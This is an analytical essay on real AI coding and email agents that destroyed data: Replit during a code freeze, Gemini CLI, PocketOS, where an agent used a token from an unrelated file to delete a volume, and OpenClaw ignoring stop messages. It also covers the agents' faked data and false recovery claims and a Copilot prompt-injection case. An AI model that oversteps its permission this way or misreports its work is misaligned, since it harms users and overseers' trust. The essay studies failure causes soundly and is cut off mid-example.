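# Competence failures and disposition failures in real AI agent mishaps

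## AI agents and three explanations of their failures

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take many actions without a person approving each one. An agent with the right access can empty a database, while a chatbot can only describe how to do it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes writing research reports, buying things online and developing software among the tasks agents do.

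Some agents have done serious damage in the course of that work. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reports that in July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's entire database. In 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations while Anthropic, the company that develops them, was testing their hacking skills. People usually explain such events in one of three ways: the model did not understand what it was doing, the people running it had left the system unprotected, or the model tends to keep going when it should stop. Each explanation suggests a different fix, and they are harder to tell apart than they seem.

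### Model, harness and deployment

A language model takes in text or images and puts out text. According to Trivedy's *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), written for the agent-software company LangChain, a model alone cannot keep a lasting record between sessions, run code, look up current information, or install the programs a job requires. The harness is the software around the model that supplies these abilities, which Trivedy sums up as "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness gives the model instructions and a set of tools, and runs a loop. In each round, the model writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought) and names an action, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result as new text and chooses again. One common tool is a command line, through which the model can run almost any program on the machine.

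The harness can also include controls. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* describes it as checking whether the agent has permission for a request before the request goes through. Writers still use the word loosely. Ezell and colleagues use the term "scaffolding", and a writer for Red Hat credits Birgitta Böckeler with distinguishing the harness that ships with a tool from the context that each developer adds to it.

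Deployment is the setting an agent works in: the machine it runs on, the data and accounts it can reach, and the people, if any, who watch it. The same model in the same harness can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. Much of the difference depends on production databases, credentials and backups. A production database is the live store of records that a working service reads and changes for its real customers, unlike a test copy, which programmers can safely break. A credential is a password or key that a system accepts as proof of permission, and a program that holds one can do whatever it allows, including things its owner never intended. A backup is a spare copy of the data, which helps only if it is recent and stored where the same mistake can't damage it.

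Mistakes do more harm in this setting than in a conversation. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's error, which is bad information that the reader may notice and discard before anything else has changed, with an agent's error, which changes something outside the conversation, often permanently. If an agent fails to check an assumption at its second step, its third and fourth steps also depend on that assumption.

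### One deletion, three tests

Each of the three explanations is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

A competence failure is harm that occurred because the model did not know, or could not do, what the situation required, though it would have acted well had it known. The test is whether a more knowledgeable model with the same degree of caution would have avoided the harm. In a disposition failure, the model had enough evidence that the action was unwanted and could have held back, but it tends to go ahead in such cases. A more cautious model with the same knowledge would have avoided the harm. A safeguard failure is harm that spread because the system around the model lacked ordinary precautions. Better protection would have stopped the damage even if the same model had taken the same action.

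In an invented case, a programmer at a small firm that sells theatre tickets online asks an agent to get some failing software tests to pass. The tests are meant to use a test database with about forty made-up customers. The agent finds that leftover records are making the tests fail and decides to wipe and rebuild the database with a standard reset command. The command reads its target from the project's settings file. A week earlier, a colleague had put the production database's address and credential in that file while debugging and forgotten to remove them. Before running the command, the agent counts the customers and gets 48,000. It writes in its chain of thought that this is a lot for test data, that somebody has probably loaded a copy of the real records, and that a reset will clear them. Then it runs the command. The firm loses its live bookings, and its latest backup is five weeks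 old.

A more knowledgeable model would have recognised the address in the settings file, because the project's documentation lists it as the live server's. If the model respects such a limit once it sees it, it would then have stopped and told the programmer. The extra knowledge would not have stopped a model that knowingly resets live databases.

The model noted in its reasoning that the figure of 48,000 was odd. A more cautious model, even if it knew no more about the address, would have investigated. Querying the most recent booking would have revealed a ticket sold two minutes earlier, and asking the programmer would have worked as well.

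Finally, better arrangements at the firm would have prevented or limited the loss, even with the same model, guess and command. Environment separation, which gives work on the test system no route to the live one, would have made the connection fail. Permission scoping, which gives the agent only the access its task needs, would have left it with a credential that could not delete customer records. A backup from the night before would not have stopped the deletion, but it would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

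Any one of the changes would have prevented the loss, or most of it, even with the other two weaknesses still in place, so all three explanations of the deletion are true. The fact that a better credential would have saved the data does not show that the model behaved well, and the settings file was still a problem even if the model's chain of thought is damning.

The tests need a standard, or they become too easy to pass. A model that knew everything would avoid every accident, a model that refused every task would delete nothing, and an agent with no access to anything is safe. The tests should assume only what one can reasonably expect, which is the knowledge and care of a competent engineer and the precautions of a reasonably run firm. People will disagree about where those standards lie, and some disputes over the cause of an accident are really disputes about the standards. Unlike the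 other two explanations, a safeguard failure never explains the whole of an accident, because it does harm only when the agent has also taken a bad action.

### The cause as a choice of what to fix

Accident investigators in aviation and industry have long traced chains of causes, and Ezell and colleagues apply this practice to AI agents. They sort contributing factors into system factors (training, standing instructions, harness), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and "cognitive errors" in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. The categories overlap by design. When a factor fits more than one, they advise choosing the category that best helps to identify a remedy.

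On that view, naming "the cause" of the ticket firm's loss partly means choosing who should act. The firm can withdraw the credential immediately. The maker of the coding tool can require a person's approval before any reset, which would protect all its customers. Only the model's developer can retrain it. Retraining is slow and its results are uncertain, but a successful change would apply wherever the model is deployed. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that blanket rules in favour of either do not help.

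In Anthropic's own incidents, the tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, attributed the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models' behaviour. In its fuller assessment the next month, Anthropic wrote that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but that Claude should still behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail.

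The cause of a failure still matters. A firm that fixes only its settings file still has an agent that guesses when it should check, and the next accident may happen through a gap nobody has thought of. Sometimes the facts needed to choose a remedy are missing. In 2025 researchers reported that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that Copilot may have failed to tell the planted commands from its user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be a competence failure and the second a disposition failure, and the public information is consistent with both.

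### Between error and disregard

The ticket firm's agent did not know that it was about to destroy live data, but it had noticed something wrong, so its ignorance was not innocent. If the count had come back as forty, the agent would have had no sign of trouble and would have made an honest mistake. If the project's instructions had forbidden any reset at that address, and the agent had repeated the rule in its chain of thought before breaking it, it would have shown knowing disregard.

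Recklessness lies between these. It means going ahead with a task without checking, despite signs that it may cause harm. A reckless driver doesn't intend to hit anyone but knows they are driving too fast. Anthropic uses the word for a model's tendency to keep trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company has also used it for ignoring explicit or commonsense safety constraints. Recklessness counts as a disposition failure when the signs were strong enough and the model tends to override them, but it is closer to a lack of skill when the signs were faint.

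The boundary is hard to draw because a model's reading of the signs may itself be slanted. Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for cases where a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that favour what it is already doing. If a model writes "Somebody has probably loaded a copy of the real records", a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether that is a fair guess or a convenient one.

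Tests have also produced cases closer to knowing disregard. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents recognise when not to act, found that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed able to detect constraints, but that "the normative disposition to act on the detection" failed. The study also warns against crediting a model with restraint when it stopped only because a tool returned an error, which leaves the model's own caution untested.

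### Dispositions without minds

Diagnosing a failure by what a model "knew" or was "inclined" to do does not require assuming that it has an inner life. Saying that a model knew something can mean that the information was in its input and that it used the information elsewhere in its work. Ezell and colleagues likewise define their cognitive errors as observable flaws in outputs or behaviour, without assuming a human-like mental state. A disposition in this sense is how readily a model behaves in a certain way, just as the fragility of a glass is how readily it breaks when dropped.

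Dispositions therefore show up as rates over many cases. On one of Anthropic's tests for destructive actions, *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. On another, which restarted models from recorded coding sessions, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48%. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on both tests, but each model's rate differed greatly between them, so a rate means little without a description of the situations that produced it. A high rate of destructive actions also doesn't establish a disposition failure by itself, because a model that often misreads commands will have a high rate too. Cases in which the warning was plainly visible and the model was able to heed it are stronger evidence.

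Serious misbehaviour does not require malice either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its own incidents, but it still judged the behaviour serious.

### The dispute over "misalignment"

Many researchers would call a disposition failure misalignment, the usual term for a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want of it. People disagree about how broadly to use the term. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, uses it broadly. In its example, a military drone shoots a child. The drone is incapable if it cannot aim, but misaligned if it learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one. Better aim would make the misaligned drone more dangerous. The essay classes many stories of deleted files as misalignment, on the grounds that Claude Code, Anthropic's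 coding agent, is perfectly capable of not deleting files.

That last step is too quick, because any program is capable of not deleting files. The diagnosis depends on whether the agent could tell that it should not delete them. The essay accepts that an agent trying to do what the user wants may fail to understand which files the user wants to keep. By the test of the more knowledgeable model, that would be a competence failure. A reader commenting on the essay also objects that if every departure from ideal behaviour is misalignment, then so is every bug in old-fashioned software, and the concept loses what made it worth having, the idea of a machine that behaves as though actively hostile.

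Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes a position between the two. It uses "misaligned" in a "mundane behavioral sense", to describe systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. The post attributes this behavior to habits that training rewarded, not to coherent bad goals or deliberate sabotage, and concedes that in many of its examples it is unclear how much of the problem is alignment and how much is capability.

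Technical classifications have the same problem. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, sorts more than 3,600 failed runs by type. Its "Alignment" category includes a run in which GPT 5.4, asked to find mentorship badges, searched for badges of any kind and did not recognise the change as a deviation. The category also includes agents that submit work they know to be bad, for instance after altering a failing test instead of repairing the code. These failures are very different, but they share a label. Because another language model assigned the labels, even the distinction between unaware and knowing agents depends on how that model interpreted the transcripts.

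### Why the diagnosis matters

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", a tool that will spread over decades, as electricity did. They argue that people can and should keep it under control, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs because the people and organisations that use AI can control it.

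The record of harm done by agents fits their view well if separate test systems and narrower credentials would have prevented most of it. It fits less well if models go ahead despite evidence in plain view and the firms that deploy them cannot reliably contain the results. Control would then depend partly on the few companies that train the models. One of them, Anthropic, searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning in its incidents and could not identify a single root cause. A more capable model should make fewer honest mistakes, but if it is disposed to press on, it can also do more damage.

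## Three deletions: Replit, Gemini CLI and PocketOS

In July 2025 an agent on Replit emptied an investor's database, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, destroyed a product manager's files. In April 2026 a third agent deleted the live records of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The people who lost the data were the first to report these incidents, and much of the press coverage focused on the apologies the agents wrote when their users confronted them. An apology written afterward is poor evidence of what went on during the event. Better evidence comes from the commands the agents ran, what people posted at the time, and the facts that a user and a company both accept even though each would rather blame the other.

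### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software founders. Replit is a platform for vibe coding, the practice of describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. Lemkin's app, its database and the agent that worked on both ran on Replit. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It is not public which model issued the command that deleted the database.

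The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, and said that three and a half days on his latest project had cost him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. But the next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic check of one small part of a program).

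The Register puts those complaints before the deletion, but later summaries confuse the order. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says the agent invented data to cover up the deletion. That would suggest the agent knew it had destroyed something and wanted nobody to notice, whereas inventing records to make a buggy app look finished would not. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's own company, also accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but the only detail it gives is that the agent wrongly said the data could not be recovered.

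By then Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. On 18 July he found his data gone. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces the agent's messages to him. The agent first said that the system had worked when he last logged in, but the database now appeared empty and something must have cleared it in between. It then wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without his permission because it had "panicked".

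`npm run` starts a script defined in the project's own files, so the command's name alone does not establish what it did. A script called `db:push` usually changes a database to match the structure described in the code, which can delete tables and all their records. Lemkin's project files would show whether this one worked that way.

The agent's explanation is also incomplete. Both SaaStr and the agent say that the agent saw empty results from the database and then ran the destructive command. If the database was already empty, the command had no records to destroy, and some earlier event must have removed them. If the records were still there, the queries came back empty for another reason, perhaps because they were directed at the wrong place, and the agent mistook a fault in its own query for data loss. Or the command ran first and emptied the database, and the agent's message reversed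 the order. The database's log would show which of these happened, but no such log seems to be public.

SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It is less clear how much anyone depended on them. The Stack called "production" a rather grand word for what looked like a pet project, built quickly to try out Replit, and SaaStr describes an app that it was still "working to build" for its community. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, used the phrase "production database" in his public statement, so the company did not contest the description.

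The best-known detail about the agent's instructions is that Lemkin warned it eleven times in capital letters. The number comes from a LinkedIn video in which he said he had told the agent eleven times "not to do this". It is not certain what "this" meant, because The Register quotes the remark directly after describing another of the agent's errors, a database of 4,000 fictional people. SaaStr's later account says the eleven warnings were about changes made during the freeze. There is better evidence for the freeze than for the count, since Lemkin's posts mentioned the freeze on the day of the deletion.

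The freeze was a request typed into a conversation, and nothing in Replit's software locked the code or the database. SaaStr concedes that the platform could not enforce a true freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that such tools could not maintain a freeze, then reported that the agent had broken a new one seconds later, in the first exchange of the day.

The agent could also reach the live records while doing development work, because the app used a single database for both. SaaStr asks whether this was its own fault, and says the team had never imagined that the preview and development databases would be the same. Replit accepts this part of the story. In his 20 July post, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV reproduces, Masad wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible.

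The agent had told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore a database. He tried one anyway, and it restored the records. His posts, as reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, date both the deletion and the rollback to 18 July. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data manually, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog, credits Replit. The OECD entry still describes the data loss as permanent, which is wrong on either account.

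The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide, which Lemkin could have read, already said that a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so its false statement about recovery may have been due to ignorance. But that ignorance doesn't explain the deletion, because the agent didn't need to know about backups to obey a freeze. If anything, an agent that believed the data was irrecoverable had more reason to leave it alone, although nobody knows whether the agent believed this before it ran the command or came up with it only when Lemkin asked.

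Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", which suggests that Replit did not yet claim to know two days after the deletion. Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem.

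The remaining evidence is mostly Lemkin's own account and his screenshots. He wrote on 18 July that readers could see all his conversations with Replit in his thread, but The Stack noted that he had not posted the precise prompts or the full sequence of events. The deletion, the shared database and the recovery are well supported because both sides agree on them. The agent's reasoning just before it ran the command is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it recognised the command as a breach of the freeze.

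### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

Anuraag Gupta's loss was smaller but more permanent. Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware. The technology news site Slashdot quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager" trying out vibe coding. He had a folder of coding experiments made with Claude, and he asked Gemini CLI to move all the files into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

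The job takes `mkdir`, which makes a folder, and `move`, which puts files in it. The agent ran `mkdir`, which failed to create the folder, but carried on as though it had worked.

Everything else followed from a quirk of Windows that Gupta worked out afterwards. It is explained in a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases. When the destination of a `move` command does not exist, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose the folder held three files: some notes, a program and a table of data. The first command renames the notes "anuraag_xyz project". The second gives the program the same name, overwriting the notes, and the third does the same with the data, overwriting the program. One file is left, containing the data under a name meant for a folder. None of these commands has to produce an error, because renaming a file is a legitimate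 operation.

According to LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder*, Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and in the file manager, then checked the path again. He opened the old folder, hoping the files were still there, and found it empty. When he asked the agent to put them back, it tried to move them out of the folder that had never existed. After several failed searches it gave up, and wrote that its `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that its later `move` commands had sent the files to an unknown location. Gupta concluded that there was no such location and that all but the last file had been overwritten. No account reports that he recovered the others.

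Gupta had not declared a freeze or forbidden anything, though anyone who asks for files to be moved obviously wants to keep them. The case against the agent therefore depends on what it could have seen. After running `mkdir`, it could have taken a moment to list the contents of the parent folder and seen that the new folder was not there. A careful engineer might do that before moving the only copies of something, although plenty of engineers would not.

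It is unclear what `mkdir` returned. If the command failed and nothing came back, the agent made a mistake that many people would make. But `mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails, so if the model received none, the harness may have lost the message. If the error did reach the model, the agent went ahead despite a visible warning. The word "silently" comes from the agent, which qualified it with "likely".

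In its closing message, quoted in *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025), the agent adds that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory. If that is accurate, the harness let the agent run commands that sent files to a place its search tools could not inspect, which would shift some of the blame from the model to the software around it. The constraints might also be why the folder was never created. But this too relies on the agent's statement.

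Gupta himself may have been one of the safeguards. By default, Gemini CLI asks the user to approve every shell command and file change, according to Osmani's *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks*. Unless Gupta had changed that setting, he would have seen the `move` commands and approved them, because they would have looked right to him. To spot the danger, he would have had to know that the folder was missing and what Windows does in that case. A person who is not a developer can hardly be expected to make the check that the agent omitted.

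The evidence is Gupta's own write-up, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, published by anuraag2601, which gives his reconstruction and the agent's messages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* accordingly says the tool "reportedly" deleted the files. The mechanism Gupta describes fits what he found, an empty folder and one surviving file, and no interested party has offered a different account. However, his account is a single witness's reconstruction after the fact, and there is no admission comparable to Replit's.

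### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

The PocketOS deletion is the best documented of the three, because the customer and the hosting company each published an account, and they had reasons to disagree. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for rental businesses. He used the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, stored his data. He lost the data on Friday 24 April 2026 and published a long post about it the next day.

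According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its key was not the one the system required. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage where Railway keeps a customer's data. The deletion required a working credential, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task.

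The credential was a token for Railway's API, which lets other programs send commands to Railway. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's system confirmed that the token was valid and deleted the volume. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

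Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the essential steps. It prints the same command, says the agent found the token on the user's machine, and agrees that the volume was in production. It also accepts that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, though Railway couldn't see Crane's screen and may have been taking his word for this. Railway could check the deletion request independently because it reached the company's servers.

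Crane says he had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. The public wording of those rules comes largely from the agent's later message, which quotes one rule never to guess and another never to run destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Crane says only that the quoted rules are "consistent with" Cursor's published instructions and his own. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. In its message, the agent treated the rule as covering the deletion anyway, since the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named. A sensible employee would read the rule the same way. But violating the plain purpose of a rule is weaker evidence of knowing disregard than violating a rule that forbids the exact act, and headlines about broken rules omit this difference.

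A Hacker News commenter said Crane had claimed on X that the agent was in plan mode, but thought this must be an exaggeration. Cursor markets plan mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane's long post mentions that plan mode failed in earlier incidents but does not say that it was on this time. If it was on, a control that Cursor advertised failed; otherwise, Crane had chosen to let the agent act without that check.

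It is harder to tell what the agent knew about the volume. It wrote afterwards that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, a short news item, warns readers to treat such details with caution because they come from the chatbot. If the agent did make that guess, staging and production may have shared one volume, so that deleting a volume that did belong to staging affected production as well. A commenter on Hacker News read it this way and thought a human could easily have made the same mistake. Alternatively, the volume may have belonged to production alone, and the agent mistook it for a staging volume. Railway's phrase "a production volume" fits both explanations.

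On either version, the agent had other reasons not to delete the volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and a mismatched key is not normally a reason to erase storage, since a developer can ask a colleague for the right one. The agent had also looked for a credential outside its task and used the token it found without knowing what else it gave access to. Crane's account of the task and the request Railway received are enough to establish these facts without the agent's apology. They would count against the agent even if the volume had contained only test data.

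Crane and Railway disagree most sharply about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively gave full access, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed. Customers could create a token for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and could limit a project token to a single environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

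Both can be partly right. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token that differ in where they work, and he does not say that any of them limits what the holder can do there. A token confined to staging would have kept the agent out of production. But Crane wanted to manage web addresses for services his customers used, which presumably required a token valid in production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token would have prevented the agent from deleting a volume. He also mentions a separate route with finer permissions, meant for outside applications acting on a user's behalf, but it is unclear whether it would have suited Crane's purpose.

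Railway also admits that its API lacked a safeguard its website had. Users who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to cancel, but API deletions took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to API deletions.

The account of the backups changed within days. Crane wrote that Railway stored volume backups in the same volume as the original data, that it disclosed this in its documentation, and that the backups were lost with the original. His most recent usable copy was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover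 the rest.

Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data" again. He explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. His post does not say which copy the recovery used. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), a column adapted from a forthcoming book, says that Railway restored the data in about an hour from the disaster backups, which were on separate storage. The hour must refer to the restoration itself, since Crane says he had already waited more than a day. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports that Crane got his files back.

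According to Railway, PocketOS ultimately lost no data. The harm was that small businesses worked through a weekend without their records, plus any confusion caused by restoring two different versions of them. Crane could not have foreseen the recovery, because he didn't control the offsite copies and, it seems, didn't know about them. Several Hacker News commenters blamed him for not keeping a recent backup of his own with another provider, and noted that his post criticized Cursor and Railway but hardly himself.

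No transcript of the session is public. Crane published the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the steps between the failed credential and the deletion. Those steps would show whether the agent ever considered that the volume might hold live data. Neither account includes Cursor's version of events.

### The cases against the three explanations

An entry in the table below counts as established if it follows from facts both sides accept. It is probable if it follows from the user's account, or from a reconstruction that fits the outcome, and nothing public contradicts it. It is undecided if a missing record could confirm or refute it. One deletion can have several causes, so an entry under one heading does not count against entries under the others.

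Of the three headings, safeguards has the strongest evidence, partly because it is the easiest to check. An outsider can establish that two systems shared a database without knowing what the model inferred. Assessing the other two headings requires knowing what the agent had in front of it just before it acted. For Replit, that means the full conversation and the database's log. For Gemini CLI, it means only whatever text `mkdir` returned. For PocketOS, it means the session transcript and a record of which environments used the deleted volume.

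| Case | Lack of competence | The model's disposition | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | **Undecided.** The agent was wrong about rollback, but no public record shows what it understood about the command or the state of the database. | **Probable.** By Lemkin's account the agent changed things during a freeze, and did so again two days later. The full prompts are not public. | **Established.** SaaStr and Replit agree that development work could reach the live database. |
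| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | **Probable.** The agent took a missing folder for a real one. Knowing that it was missing would have prevented the loss. | **Undecided.** The answer depends on whether an error message from `mkdir` reached the model. | **Probable.** A second copy of the files would have saved them. Whether Gupta approved the commands is unclear. |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | **Undecided.** The agent said it took the deletion to be limited to staging. No transcript confirms this, and it is unclear whether the environments shared a volume. | **Probable.** The agent deleted storage that nobody had asked it to delete, with a token from an unrelated file. Its reasoning at the time is not public. | **Established.** Railway accepts that the token had more access than the work required and that API deletions took effect at once. |

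## The case for lack of competence

The Replit and PocketOS deletions do not prove anything general about error, because too little is public about what the two agents understood. A broader argument starts from how little an agent can observe. A model works from what it learned in training and from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and never inspects a disk, a database or an inbox directly. If the text in the context window is wrong about the system, or no longer includes something the user said, a model with no tendency to override anybody can still do great harm.

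Gemini CLI moved files into a folder it had failed to create. An instruction from early in a session can drop out of the text the model sees before the agent acts. When that text is missing information, the model may guess, as the PocketOS agent wrote that it did about the volume it deleted.

If errors like these cause most of the harm, agents should fail more often on longer tasks, because there is more to misread and more text in which to lose an instruction. There is no obvious reason why a willingness to ignore instructions would depend on length. Evidence that failures happen mostly on long or large tasks would therefore favour error as the explanation, although a long task also gives a reckless agent more chances to act recklessly.

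### The OpenClaw email deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Hers ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it messages from her phone. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began clearing out her inbox anyway, and later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

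The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his blog and described her screenshots. In one command the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

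Yue attributed the deletion to the agent losing her original instruction during compaction, which she wrote was triggered by the size of her real inbox. When the context window fills up, the harness compacts the earlier conversation by replacing it with a shorter version. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards detail to save space. If the shorter version kept the task but left out Yue's requirement to approve each step, the model had no information about that requirement.

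The agent's earlier behavior gives her explanation some support. According to her replies in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the same workflow had run for weeks on a small "toy" inbox without trouble, and the main change she described was the amount of email. An agent inclined to ignore such an instruction would probably have done so at least once during those weeks.

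Still, this is Yue's inference, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as her statement. The compacted text would show whether she is right, but it does not seem to be public. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, might have missed one, and had not yet worked that part out. A leftover instruction would have encouraged the agent to act.

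The lost condition may not explain everything, either. Yue had asked for suggestions, which doesn't authorize deleting anything, even without a rule about approval. Perhaps compaction reduced her whole request to something like "clean up the inbox". Even then, a careful assistant might have shown her a list before trashing everything older than a certain date.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if it had lost the instruction before the deletion.

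Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, because those were new. The model may not have read them. If it did and carried on, that would be strong evidence of a bad disposition. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", which she never sent by itself. According to its release notes, OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). Before that release, the harness had probably treated Yue's messages as ordinary conversation.

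OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a documentation page for a later version, says that a setting determines whether ordinary messages reach the model during a task or wait until the task ends. Yue's setting is unknown. If her messages were waiting in a queue, the model could not have obeyed them. The screenshots are consistent with this, since the agent responded even to her 6:00 question only with more commands.

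The deletion was therefore probably a competence failure, because the model would likely have waited if it had still had the instruction. It was also a failure of the harness. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) points out that Yue had stated her limit explicitly and that the agent's memory system dropped it. OpenClaw has a file that survives compaction, MEMORY.md, but the agent wrote Yue's rule there only after the deletion.

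### The "Hot Mess of AI" study

What happened in one inbox can't show how agents usually fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a failing AI system is more likely to pursue the wrong goal consistently or to be a "hot mess", acting in ways that serve no goal. They gave models the same task many times and measured how much their mistakes varied. They did the research in summer 2025, in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

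Their method uses an old distinction in statistics. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, which is consistent error. A scale that reads high one morning and low the next has variance, which is inconsistent error. For errors measured as squared distances from the right answer, the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model several times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly, normally at least 30 times per question. The runs differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. For most of the multiple-choice questions, they also varied the worked examples before the question.

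The paper's main measure is "error-incoherence", the share of a model's total error across a set of questions that comes from variance. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent part. The score measures how inconsistent a model's errors are, not how common they are, so a model that is almost always right can have a high score.

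### Ten runs of one task

The calculation is easiest to follow for SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which an agent repairs real bugs in open-source software. Hägele and colleagues scored each repair's unit tests as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then measured the squared distance between that row of scores and a row of all 1s.

Suppose a repair has five unit tests, and two agents each attempt it ten times. Agent A fails the fifth test every time and passes the others. Agent B also fails one test per attempt, but which test it fails varies, and over the ten attempts it fails each test twice. Both agents fail a fifth of the tests, so each has an error of 0.20.

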